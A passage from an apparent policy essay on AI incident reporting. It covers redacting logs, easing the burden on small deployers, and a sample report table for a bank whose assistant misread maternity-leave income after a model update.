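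Incident reports can reveal customers' finances, trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the full logs for investigators who request them. Details of an attack may have to stay private until developers have a defence. Neither concern justifies withholding the failure itself from other deployers, for example by not telling other banks that a certain model misreads a certain kind of payslip.

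The burden on small deployers is the most serious objection, because a small lender cannot be expected to find the cause of a fault in someone else's model. It should only have to describe what it saw, and the software company, which has more staff and more clients, could add the technical details. The lender should also have to report only once. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Developers could also reduce the work by automatically attaching the model version and a request number to each output.

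### The minimum useful report

A first report can be short. The example below is what the bank and the software company might send the developer on 5 April.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contact and current state | Names at both companies; loan advice switched off today |
| What happened | Assistant told customers on maternity leave that they had no income; one took out an expensive loan |
| When | First known case 9 March, latest 2 April |
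| System | Exact model version and settings; assistant version; no change to the system prompt since January |
| Example | Full input and output for an invented customer; request numbers for the real cases |
| Repeatability | Wrong in 11 of 20 runs with the new model, and in none of 20 with the old one |
| Exposure | 2 known cases in about 23,000 conversations since the update |
| How found | A complaint, then a search of conversations that mention maternity pay |
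| Suspected cause | Model update; not confirmed |
| Records kept | All inputs and outputs since 1 February |

The repeatability field may be the most valuable. If the update made no difference, the chance of all 11 errors falling in the new model's runs would be about 1 in 14,000, so 40 runs are enough to strongly suspect that the update caused the errors. The exposure field keeps readers from mistaking two cases for a reliable rate, which is especially important because the search could have missed others.

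The developer should reply to both companies within a few days and say whether it can reproduce the fault and whether anyone else has reported it. Once it has investigated, it should tell them whether it changed a risk estimate, control or requirement in its own hazard analysis, added a new hazard, or left the analysis unchanged. The bank needs that answer to update its log and decide whether to switch the loan advice back on.
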